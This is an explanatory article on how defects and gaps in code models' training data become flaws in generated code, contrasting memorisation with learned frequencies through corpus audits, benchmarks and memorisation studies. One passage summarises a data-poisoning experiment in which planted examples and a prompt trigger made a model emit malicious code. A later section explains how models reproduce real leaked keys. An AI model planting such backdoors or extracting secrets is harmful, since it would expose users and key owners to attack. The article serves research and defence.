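# How flaws in training code become flaws in generated code: memorisation and the learned distribution

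## What does a code model learn from, and how much of it is flawed?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Given a request in plain English or a half-finished file, it produces the code that should come next. Products such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code put these models inside the tools programmers already use. The models learn to write code from a training corpus, a very large body of existing code and text. Much of it comes from public sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish a program, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. This public code contains bugs, security holes, calls to functions that no longer exist, and passwords that programmers forgot to remove.

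Code models produce all of these flaws too. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 studies and reported that bugs often arise because the models train on public code that is known to contain them. That is plausible, but similar flaws in training code and generated code do not establish that one caused the other. The first step is to explain how anything in a training file can affect what a model writes later.

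### From training text to generated code

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, an operator or part of a name. Its basic operation is to take the tokens so far and assign a probability to every token that could follow. Suppose a programmer wants a function that accepts anyone aged 18 or over, and has typed:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age
```

A model might assign a probability of 0.80 to `>=`, 0.15 to `>` and 0.05 to `==`. (These numbers are invented, and a real model also spreads a little probability over many thousands of other tokens.) The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token, here probably `18`. If it picks `>`, the function runs without an error but rejects everyone who is exactly 18.

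The model's probabilities come from training. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes models as learning statistical patterns by predicting the next token across a large dataset. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the training program gives the model part of a file, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Mathematically, pre-training minimises the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). The adjustment rewards matching the file, so if a programmer typed `>` where `>=` was correct, it makes `>` more probable. Many such steps produce the learned distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to each possible continuation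 of a given context.

Fine-tuning comes after pre-training and uses far less data. Developers train the model further on selected examples, or on human preferences between answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, places most of the noise, outdated calls and insecure habits in the pre-training data, and curated material in the later stage. Because of this later training, the finished model's probabilities do not simply reflect how often each pattern appears in public code.

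One more step separates the probabilities from the code on the screen. Most systems sample, which means they draw the next token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature reshapes the odds before the draw. With temperature *T*, the probability *p* of token *i* becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1, the draw follows the learned distribution unchanged. In the example above, lowering *T* to 0.8 cuts the chance of `>` from 15% to about 11%, and at 0.5 it is about 3%. Near zero, the system always takes `>=`. A defect with a modest probability therefore appears in only some attempts, so measuring it requires many attempts per task. Lowering the temperature does not prevent all flaws, because it makes a flawed token more likely when that token is already the most likely one.

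### Defects in a file and flaws in the corpus

A defect is a flaw in a particular piece of code. The word covers quite different things:

| Kind of defect | One-line example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison operator | `while i <= len(items):` | If the loop reads `items[i]`, its last pass runs off the end of the list |
| SQL query built from raw input | `q = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"` | A visitor can type database commands in place of a name |
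| Removed library call | `df = df.append(row)` | Version 2.0 of pandas, a Python data library, dropped this function, so the program crashes |
| Hard-coded key | `API_KEY = "91f0c7..."` | Anyone who can read the code can use the account |
| Swallowed exception | `except Exception: pass` | The error vanishes and the program carries on with bad data |

Poor structure, such as one function doing ten jobs, also counts as a defect. The same piece of code can have several defects. He and colleagues give the example of a registration page of about twenty lines that builds its SQL from raw input, calls the missing pandas function and has no error handling around the database.

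The MITRE Corporation maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of security weakness. SQL injection, in the second row above, is CWE-89. A separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular software. Researchers look for weaknesses by running the code and attacking it, or by using a static analyser, a program that searches code for known bad patterns without running it.

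A corpus can be flawed even when every file in it is fine. He and colleagues list imbalance between languages and subjects, duplicated material, and missing coverage, for instance of code for devices with very little computing power. Inspecting files one at a time will not reveal these corpus-level flaws. Researchers give them at least as much attention as defective files. Of the 114 papers, 29 deal with imbalance and 26 with missing diversity, compared with 21 for incorrect code and 13 for insecure code. The two kinds of flaw are sometimes hard to separate. A file that calls `df.append` was correct when its author wrote it and became defective when pandas changed. If the corpus also holds few examples of the replacement call, that shortage is a second problem that deleting the old file would not solve.

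### An audit of The Stack v2

Few developers of strong models say what is in their training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked the top 50 models on one coding leaderboard and found two with open training data, both from the StarCoder2 family. Those models learned from The Stack v2, a public collection of source code that the BigCode project drew from the Software Heritage archive. The collection is 68 terabytes, covers 619 programming languages, and is open for anyone to inspect.

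Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for buggy and vulnerable files in The Stack v2 without reading the code. Git, the system most projects use to track changes, identifies each version of a file by a fingerprint computed from its contents. It records changes in commits, each with a short message from the programmer. World of Code, a research archive of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public projects, links every version to the commits that created or changed it. The researchers looked up the fingerprints of files in The Stack v2 to see whether any project had later changed that exact version. They treated the older version as buggy if the commit message for the change contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as vulnerable if the message cited a CVE number.

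The full collection held 582,933,549 distinct file versions. Of these, 17.30% had a newer version, and bug fixes accounted for 17.31% of the updated files. The cleaned edition, which BigCode had filtered and stripped of near-duplicates, held 87,175,702 files, and the corresponding figures were 10.18% and 14.36%. Multiplying the percentages suggests that a known fix exists for about 3% of the files in the full collection and 1.5% in the cleaned one. These estimates are rough because the percentages for newer versions come from samples of files, while those for bug fixes come from samples of commits.

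The researchers searched the whole cleaned edition for known vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, with later versions that fix a known vulnerability, involving 6,947 distinct CVEs. The repairs were not new when The Stack v2 appeared in 2024, since the median date of the commits that updated files was June 2020.

The keyword method can both overcount and undercount bugs. Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 of the matching commits, and three were not clearly bug fixes. A commit with "fix" in its message may also change several files when only one had the bug. These errors inflate the count. But the method misses bugs that nobody has noticed, as well as the many that programmers fix under a message like "update parser". About 58% of the files in the full collection were first versions that no one ever changed. The researchers suspect that hardly anyone used these files, though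 they concede that this is an inference. The files may be sound, or they may have bugs that nobody looked for. The 3% is best read as the share of files missing a fix that already existed, and the true share of defective files is probably higher.

### Why the old versions survive

Programmers can reuse a library by naming it as a dependency and letting a package manager fetch it, which makes it easy to get a repaired version later. They can also copy the library's files into their own project, but then the copy isn't automatically updated when the original is repaired. A fork, which is a copy of an entire project under a new owner, also misses repairs if its owner stops taking changes from the original.

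In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022), Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus gave the name "orphan vulnerabilities" to security flaws that persist in copied code after being fixed elsewhere. They followed four cases, in the image library libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and a compression package, and found thousands of projects still carrying the vulnerable file, some of them active and popular. Dependabot, a widely used tool for warning about insecure dependencies, had flagged none of these cases in projects that were not forks. They then sent fixes to a number of maintainers, but few accepted them.

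Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) started from 3,615 vulnerabilities instead of four and counted more than 3 million vulnerable copies in over 700,000 projects, excluding plain forks. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) surveyed 374 developers for *Beyond Dependencies* and found that people who copy code worry little about bugs in it, although they would use a package manager for copied code if one existed.

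Copying also affects how often a model is trained on each version of a file. Forks made after a bug appears but before it is fixed carry the bug, so, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out, the buggy version may be more common in collected data than the repaired one. Suppose forty projects copy a file before the repair and five copy it afterwards. Removing exact duplicates reduces forty identical files to one, but copies with a changed header or a renamed variable still count as different files. Stricter filters also remove near-duplicates, but a one-line fix leaves two files almost identical, so a filter may keep the flawed one and discard the repaired one.

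### How often generated code is flawed now

Models have become much better at writing code that works, but the security of that code has lagged behind. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading system had solved 97.00% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from open-source projects.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested 32 models on 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, nearly always at temperature 0.8, for 380,800 programs in all. Each task involves an operation that the prompt does not identify as security-sensitive. One test checks whether the program works, and another attacks it. The newest flagship models wrote working but insecure code in 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of single attempts. Newer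 models wrote more code that was both working and secure than older ones, but every model family still produced working code that was insecure, and some weaknesses hardly became less common. For example, almost every model, old or new, writes text from outside users into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries.

Results are worse on larger tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code, and asked six coding agents (models that can read files, run programs and test their own work) to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%. These figures don't estimate performance on everyday code, because every task came from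 a place where human programmers had already made a serious mistake. On SusVibes, another set of project-scale tasks, Kadam found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten.

The measured rates also depend on the method. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 48.4% to 62.4% of outputs from seven older models, using its own set of 500 prompts. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark study of GitHub Copilot in which a static analyser found the target weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual review found it in 73.84%. Comparing the 13% or 28% with the 3% from The Stack v2 therefore doesn't show that models amplify the flaws in their data. The 3% covers files of every sort, many of which handle nothing an attacker could use, while the output figures come from tasks chosen for their security risk.

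The rate of flawed output also cannot show where the flaws came from. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with one added sentence asking for secure code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Its training data had not changed, so the lower figure cannot directly measure what the data contained. Their security experts reviewed 120 failed attempts and judged that some models had recalled the original vulnerable program from memory, while Kimi-K3 had mostly left out any protection that the description did not specify.

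A comparison between languages has the same ambiguity. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether programs properly verify signed login tokens. Among the programs that worked, 73% of those in Go failed the security test, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will decode a token, and almost every Python sample named one. The models may have learned to include that argument from Python files that all had to include it, or they might have supplied it anyway from the library's documentation. We can't tell which from counts of insecure programs, nor can we tell whether a model is reproducing particular flawed files or writing new flawed code from patterns it learned across many.

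## What are the two proposed mechanisms, and how could they be told apart?

The review by He and colleagues is the fullest attempt to explain how flaws pass from training data into generated code. Its first version, posted in May 2026, listed 18 ways this can happen. Ten were "direct mappings", in which the model reproduces an explicit defect in its training files. The other eight were "indirect mappings", in which the files may be sound but a flaw in the corpus as a whole distorts the distribution the model learns. SYSUSELab, the research group behind the review, called this a causal framework on its project page.

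The two proposed mechanisms correspond roughly to memorisation and the learned distribution. In the first, the model reproduces specific training text, including its defects. In the second, it writes new flawed code because of frequencies and associations it learned from many examples.

A later version of the review replaced the causal framework with 12 "relationship families", which have cautious names such as Defect-Pattern Carryover and Underexposure-Associated Quality Gaps. The researchers searched each paper for links between problems in training data and problems in generated code, and counted each distinct link once per paper. They found 101 links in 67 of the 114 papers. He and colleagues warn that the width of a band in their diagram of these links reflects the number of papers, not the strength of the effect.

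The warning is needed because papers in the same family can provide very different kinds of evidence. Among the ten papers on vulnerable code, Jahanshahi and Mockus's audit of The Stack v2 counted flawed files but tested no model. In another, researchers planted malicious examples in the training data, and the model then produced the planted code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That experiment is evidence that flawed training data causes flawed output, but only when the data is deliberately poisoned.

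### Where the fault lies and what the model learns

The original scheme conflated two questions: whether the fault lies in single files or in the whole corpus, and whether the model learns specific text or frequencies. Under the scheme, defective files lead to copying and corpus-level flaws lead to skewed probabilities, but several of its entries don't fit this pattern.

Duplication is the clearest case. He et al. classified it as indirect because excess copies are a flaw in the corpus rather than in any one file. But the effect they describe is memorisation. Models trained on heavily duplicated parts of The Stack tend to regenerate entire library functions word for word. They also classified leaked benchmark answers as indirect, although a model that has seen the answers can recite them.

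Some of the direct mappings have the opposite problem. For example, He and colleagues treat a model as having memorised `urllib2`, a Python 2 module for fetching web pages that does not exist in Python 3, when the model uses it in a new task. The model has learned the module's name, but the program around it is new, so no training file contains the whole output. They also attribute insecure code to memorised snippets, but support this with an argument about frequency, that models often call `eval()`, a function that runs any text it receives as code, because such unsafe habits are common in public Python. For badly structured code, they hardly mention copying and describe a corpus with so many sprawling Java files that the model picks up the style.

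One kind of fault appears under both direct and indirect mappings. Comments that don't match their code are classed as direct and mismatched descriptions in an instruction dataset as indirect, though He and colleagues name the same mechanism for both and cite the same study.

Keeping the two questions apart gives four combinations:

| | The model learns specific text | The model learns frequencies |
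|---|---|---|
| The fault is in single files | Many projects contain a copy of one vulnerable decompression routine, and the model reproduces it with the hole | Many unrelated tutorials build SQL queries from raw input, and the model does the same in a new program |
| The fault is in the make-up of the corpus | A sound function for English text appears hundreds of times, and the model reproduces it in a program that must handle Turkish names | Nearly all the examples run on large servers, and the model writes code that exhausts the memory of a small device |

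Copying can produce a defect that no training file had. The function for English text, for example, was correct where its author used it but became wrong when the model copied it elsewhere.

The later version of the review separates faulty files from gaps in the corpus, the rows of this table, by putting obsolete training code in one family and a shortage of examples of the current call in another. But it doesn't separate the columns, because in both families the model could have copied a particular text or followed a general pattern.

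### How training turns frequencies into probabilities

The distribution pathway follows from the way training works. Take a context *c*, and let *q*(*x* | *c*) be the share of its occurrences in the corpus in which token *x* comes next. Averaged over the occurrences of *c*, the quantity that pre-training minimises is

$$-\sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\log p(x \mid c)$$

This loss is smallest when *p*(*x* | *c*) equals *q*(*x* | *c*) for every token. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not the frequent choice is correct.

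Suppose the corpus has 10,000 places where a program checks a minimum age, and 800 of them (8%) use `>` where `>=` is correct. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the wrong operator, its average loss at these places is

$$-0.08\log p - 0.92\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = 0.08.

The 10,000 places are similar, but their variable names, comments and surrounding code differ, so their frequencies combine only if the model treats them as alike. Treating them as alike is how a model can write an age check for a program it has never seen, and also how the wrong operator gets into that program.

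How often the flaw appears then depends on temperature. At temperature 1, the model writes the wrong operator in 8% of attempts. At 0.5, the rate falls to 0.08² / (0.08² + 0.92²), or about 0.75%. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the flaw never appears. A flaw that is in the majority becomes more frequent as temperature falls. If 6,000 of the 10,000 places are wrong, the model makes the error 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding.

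Deleting one of the 800 flawed examples and retraining the model lowers the expected rate from 8% to 7.99%. Detecting a difference that small would take more than a hundred million samples from each model, and random variation between training runs would hide it anyway. Deleting half of the flawed examples lowers the rate to about 4.2%, and deleting all of them lowers it to zero. So the 800 examples together cause the flaw, though no single one has a measurable effect.

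Greedy decoding can hide even large changes. In the case with 6,000 wrong examples and 4,000 correct ones, the model still makes the error every time after losing 1,999 wrong examples, but never makes it after losing 2,001. A researcher who looked only at the most likely output could therefore conclude that cleaning the data does nothing or that it solves everything, depending on whether they had deleted more than 2,000 wrong examples.

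These figures assume that the model reproduces the corpus frequencies exactly and that fine-tuning has not shifted them in its output. Neither assumption holds perfectly for real models, but the figures show what to expect if corpus frequencies cause the flaws.

### When one text supplies all the examples

Another example is a file that programmers have copied into 200 projects, with an unusual opening comment and the same age-check error further down. In the corpus, the same code follows that comment all 200 times, so training pushes the probability of each successive token towards 1.

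If a file appears only once in the corpus, its opening is also followed by the same text 100% of the time, but the trained model may give that text a much lower probability. Each copy adjusts the model further towards the exact text, while the rest of the corpus adjusts it towards more ordinary continuations. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models rarely reproduce text repeated only a few times, and become much more likely to do so as the number of copies grows.

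Small differences in token probability greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage, because it has to get every token right. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole passage about once in 200 attempts at temperature 1. If each has a probability of 0.99, it does so 61% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that above 99%. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, similarly describe memorisation as a case where other continuations remain possible but the probabilities are "so sharply peaked that one sequence dominates". They add that the peak can cover a group of near-identical versions, such as ones that differ only in punctuation.

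Carlini and colleagues give a precise test for this. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if two things are true:

- the training corpus contains some passage *p* of *k* tokens, followed immediately by *s*
- the model produces exactly *s* when given *p*, under greedy decoding.

Researchers choose the lengths of the prefix and the continuation they check. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), for example, uses a 32-token prefix and checks the next 32 tokens. The test takes fairly little compute because it requires no retraining, but researchers need to know what was in the corpus.

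Even an exact match does not prove memorisation, because some code is so predictable that any good model would write it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after a training stage that included a particular set of Python functions. The later version reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, but the earlier version already reproduced 1.2%, either because it had been trained on nearly identical code or because the functions were easy to guess.

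### Measuring the effect of removing examples

A stricter definition asks what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training example *x* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here *S* is a random part of the corpus, *A*(*S*) is a model trained on it, and *M* measures how well that model predicts *x*. The first term averages *M* over models trained on *x*, and the second over models that were not. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on memorised private data, explains that both groups learn from the same kind of material, so whatever a model could work out about *x* from the rest of the corpus cancels out. Predictable code therefore scores close to zero.

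Zhang and colleagues estimated the score by training 400 small models for each of three collections of English text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. *M* was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, while a report on stock options, one of many written from the same template, scored 0.04.

Under this definition, code that is copied many times can be easy to extract and still have a counterfactual score near zero. The file with the age-check error has 200 copies. A model trained on a random quarter of the corpus without one particular copy still sees about 50 of the others, so it predicts the file just as well. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency among news articles with near-duplicates, where the score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

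To measure the effect of a copied file, one has to remove all its copies together. The same approach works for a whole class of flawed examples. Let *D* be the corpus, *C* the set to remove, and *F* the rate at which a model produces the flaw on a set of test tasks *T*. The effect of *C* is then

$$\Delta(C \Rightarrow T)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(A(D),T)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[F(A(D\setminus C),T)\big]$$

where the averages run over repeated training. Zhang and colleagues do not define a measure for whole classes, but they do have one for the influence of a single training example on a different text. When they picked a news article at random from outside the training data, they found that every individual training article had almost no influence on how well the models predicted it. They explain that models learn patterns shared by many examples, so one example more or less makes little difference.

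The class measure gives each pathway a testable definition. For memorisation, *C* is every copy of one text, *T* is a set of prompts taken from that text, and removing *C* should stop the model from reproducing it. For the distribution pathway, *C* is every example of the flaw and *T* is a set of new tasks. Removing the whole class should clearly lower the rate of the flaw, but removing any one text should have almost no effect. In the age-check example, the effect is 0.08 for removing all 800 flawed places and about 0.00009 for removing any one.

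Deleting a class of files to remove a flaw also removes useful code, and the model may get worse at the task because it has fewer examples. Replacing each flawed line with a corrected one gives a better comparison because the rest of the corpus stays the same.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Carlini and colleagues rejected the counterfactual definition for large language models because it can require hundreds or thousands of training runs. *TRAP* shows that a single pair of models, each trained on a different random half of the corpus, gives the right answer on average, but the result from any one pair is noisy. As a substitute that needs less computation, Meeus and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved before and after it trained on the code in question.

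### Two kinds of learning or two ends of a scale?

The case for a single scale is that the same training process produces both results. When many different files contain similar contexts, the model learns how often each continuation occurs among them. When nearly all the relevant examples are copies of one text, the likeliest continuation is that text. There is no obvious point between these cases where one mechanism stops and the other starts. *Memory Dial* (2026) cites survey work that places exact recall at one end of a spectrum and "distributional reuse" at the other. Definitions that divide the spectrum need a threshold. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) counts a sequence as counterfactually memorised only if the difference between the two groups of models is "large".

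One set of copies can also contribute to both mechanisms. Suppose the model treats the age check in the 200 copied files as similar to the other 10,000. The copies then raise the share of wrong operators from 8% to 9.8%, so they make the error slightly more common in new programs as well as making their own text easy to reproduce.

Some results fall between the two pathways. Meeus and colleagues looked for functions whose logic a model had reproduced with different code. They gave the model the start of each function and the code before it, but no description of what the function should do. A coding agent then tried to run the original and the model's version on ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as "functionally memorised" if at least 80% of the results matched, the text was substantially different, and an earlier version of the model had failed to reproduce the behaviour. This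 was true of 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities, and the later model wrote a completely restructured function with the same logic. The earlier model's attempt matched on none of the inputs.

If such a function has a wrong value or a faulty rule, the model could reproduce the defect without reproducing the text. The defect would then be neither a copy in the usual sense nor a general pattern in the language, such as a common way of writing a loop.

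Python functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions it reproduced in different words had few textual copies (0.9 on average) but about 83 neighbours with similar logic written differently, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The two kinds of reproduction seem to lie on a scale, where repeating one text encourages recitation and repeating an idea in many forms encourages the model to learn the idea separately from its wording.

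There is some doubt about how many of these cases are memorised. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the later model had also trained on other material, which may have made it better at programming in general. They reduced the problem by choosing functions with specific logic, such as business rules, that a model is unlikely to produce without having seen it. General skill is unlikely to explain a match on fixed values for several cities, but it might explain a match on a more ordinary function.

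The same evidence can also support the view that there are two kinds of learning. In a statistical model that included both kinds of neighbour, textual copies predicted word-for-word reproduction, while neighbours with similar logic did not reliably do so. Neighbours with similar logic did predict reproduction of logic alone, on which textual copies had only a marginal effect. *Memory Dial* also cites studies that have begun to find internal representations that correlate with either recalling text or producing something new. If a model used different components to recite and to compose, treating the two as ends of a single scale would miss an important difference between them.

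I​n my​​ ​v​i​e​w​,​ ​​​the scale is the better description for now.

The internal differences found so far are correlations, and a gradual change in how a model uses its training examples could also produce them. Even if memorisation and the learned distribution are two ends of a scale, they are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Removing every copy of one file can stop a model from reproducing it, but barely affects a pattern that appears in thousands of other files.

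### Where the predictions differ

If a flaw comes from near one end of the scale, five tests should help to show which:

| Test | If the model memorised a specific text | If the model learned frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Count the copies | The flaw becomes more likely as copies of that text increase | The flaw follows its share among all similar examples |
| Change the context | The flaw depends on a distinctive opening or surrounding passage | The flaw appears in many unrelated programs that do the same job |
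| Delete and retrain | Removing all copies of one text stops the reproduction | Removing one text changes almost nothing, and removing the class lowers the rate |
| Paraphrase the prompt | A small change can make the output collapse | The output changes gradually |
| Change the temperature | The passage survives most ordinary settings and is most reliable at low ones | Low temperature suppresses a minority flaw and strengthens a majority one |

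Deletion gives the most direct evidence because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged. It needs to cover every copy, including slightly altered ones. Researchers should also sample at temperature 1, since greedy decoding can hide a gradual improvement.

Counting copies is easier, but programmers also rewrite popular code, discuss it and teach it in tutorials. A link between the number of copies and a flaw in the output may therefore come partly from this other material. Separating textual copies from similar logic, as Meeus and colleagues did, helps with part of the problem.

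The context test works best for long, distinctive passages. A short flaw such as `>` in place of `>=` fits into so many programs that its appearance is very weak evidence of copying from any one source. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that loops and conditions are among the code that models most often memorise, but mostly in an inexact form. Because such code is so common, a near match may come from one memorised file or from a pattern learned across thousands of files.

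Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, developed the paraphrase test for code models. They altered each prompt in small steps that would not change a person's answer, and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. In their illustration, which uses ordinary text, GPT-4o's completion of a Shakespeare poem deteriorated abruptly as they disturbed the prompt, while its completion of a recent BBC article deteriorated gradually.

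Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden drop may instead occur because the model knows too little about the task to cope with a variation. The test can also miss memorisation. A model that has learned the logic of a particular function may reproduce it after a reworded prompt, and the result would look like general knowledge.

Varying the temperature is the weakest of the five tests, because a flaw that persists at low temperature may be either memorised or the majority choice across thousands of files, as in the example where 60% of the age checks were wrong. If the flaw disappears at low temperature, it was probably a minority choice.

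Researchers can't run all these tests on every model. Rewording a prompt requires only access to the model, and changing the temperature requires a system that exposes the setting. Counting copies requires the training corpus, which developers of strong models rarely publish. The deletion test requires the corpus and enough computing power to retrain the model.

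## When does a model reproduce specific flawed code word for word?

Code models can repeat long passages of their training data exactly. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 20,000 pieces of code with CodeParrot, an open model for Python, without giving it a prompt. They searched its training data for matches of at least six identical lines. About 57% of the outputs contained a match, and the outputs included 40,125 different memorised snippets, some more than 50 lines long. One memorised passage was a function that built a database query from raw input, which left it open to SQL injection.

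Models can therefore reproduce flawed code they have memorised. How much flawed code reaches users this way depends on which passages models memorise and how many of those contain defects.

### Copies, model size and type of text

Other researchers give a model the opening of a training passage and check whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. The best-known rates from this kind of test are high, but the researchers chose the passages because models were likely to have memorised them.

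For *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen started with Python files that had at least five copies on GitHub. They kept 1,000 passages that one mid-sized model could already complete from a longer opening. The largest model they tested, CodeGen-Mono with 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), completed 47% of them. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) describes this result as extraction of up to 47% of the training code, a far larger claim than the experiment supports.

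Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2 on 1,000 Java passages, each with more than three copies in The Stack v2. The version with 15 billion parameters completed 54.9%. To measure the effect of copies, they fine-tuned the model on 20,000 other Java files, going through the files three times, and grouped passages by how often they occurred in those files:

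| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Completed before fine-tuning | Completed after | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

The first column shows that the model could complete 30% of the most-copied passages before fine-tuning on them, even though Salerno and colleagues had filtered out files that closely resembled anything in The Stack. Either the Java was predictable or the same text had reached the model inside other files. About half of the 60.9% is therefore not due to fine-tuning.

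Even the increases may exaggerate the effect of copying, because text that recurs across files differs from text that doesn't. The researchers classified the passages with three copies and found that 63% were licences or documentation. A standard licence may be easier to learn than an unusual function, regardless of how many copies there are of each.

Extra passes over the data have a similar effect to extra copies. The smallest StarCoder2, with 3 billion parameters, completed 26.3% of the most-copied passages before fine-tuning, 45.9% after one pass and 63.1% after three.

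Larger models generally memorise more. On Al-Kaswan and colleagues' 1,000 passages, the memorisation rate rose from 10% for the smallest CodeGen-Mono model to 47% for the largest. Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models memorise more of the data they are fine-tuned on, but their figures support that only for passages with more than three copies. For passages with one, two or three copies, memorisation rose more in the largest model than in the smallest.

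The type of text also makes a large difference. The largest StarCoder2 completed 81% of passages that mainly held data, such as dictionaries and lists of values, and 76% of licences, but only 35% of program logic. The gap narrows as models grow. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that the smallest CodeGen-Mono completed 38% of the data passages and 6% of the logic, while the largest completed 69% and 44%. The figures for logic are relevant to defects because most bugs are in the logic.

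These rates are hard to apply to current commercial models. Those models are larger, which should increase memorisation, but they also go through much more training after the first stage. When Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the largest StarCoder2 on their 20,000 Java files, its completion rate for passages from The Stack v2 fell from 54.9% to 23.5%, with most of the drop in the first pass. The model may have lost the old passages, or it may still store them but no longer reproduce them in this test.

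### Leaked passwords and keys

A leaked access key is the clearest case of a defect that a model must have memorised, because a random key can't come from a general pattern the way a wrong comparison operator can. For example, a test key for the payment company Stripe ends in 24 characters, each a letter or digit. That allows about 10<sup>43</sup> combinations, so a model that writes a genuine key has not guessed it.

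Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, gave five open models 1,200 completion tasks each, covering six kinds of keys and similar credentials. The models produced 2,684 plausible strings, and the researchers judged 1,076 of them to be real, with between 95 and 358 from each model. The total of 1,076 may count the same key more than once if several models produced it.

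A string counted as real if the service accepted it, or if a search of GitHub found it somewhere other than in a usage example. Neither check shows that the string was in a particular model's training data. Training data is by far the most likely source, because a model is unlikely to guess a real string by chance. But Nie and colleagues did not search for the strings there, even for StarCoder2, whose training data is public. Their count may also be too low, because a key that its owner had cancelled and deleted from GitHub would fail both checks.

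Yang and colleagues traced strings in CodeParrot's 20,000 outputs to its training data, and found exact matches for 25 keys, 25 IP addresses and 914 email addresses. The 25 keys are far fewer than 1,076, but the evidence for each is stronger. They also found a StarCoder output that matched a file on GitHub except for the email address. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses in its training data, and the output apparently contained the substitute. It also contained genuine cryptocurrency addresses, which the developers had not replaced.

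The model's probabilities also differ between real and fake keys. Nie and colleagues compared 100 real Google keys that StarCoder2 produced with 100 fake ones. For the real keys, the probability of the correct token was lower for the first few tokens but rose above 0.9 by the tenth, which is the sharp peak that Lemley and Cooper describe as a mark of memorisation. For many of the fake keys, the probabilities at that point were scattered between 0 and 0.9.

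Even a leaked key may involve both memorisation and the learned distribution. The key's characters come from specific training text, but writing keys into programs is common across public code. If a model generates a fake key, it leaks no secret, but the user may replace it with a real one and publish the program. Removing every real key from the training data would stop the leaks, but the model would still write keys into programs.

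### What happens when developers remove duplicates

Yang and colleagues found that snippets with more copies in CodeParrot's training data also appeared more often in its output, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They recommended removing duplicates, which should reduce memorisation if copies cause it. CodeParrot's developers had already removed identical files, but that left in any licence or function that programmers had pasted into thousands of otherwise different files.

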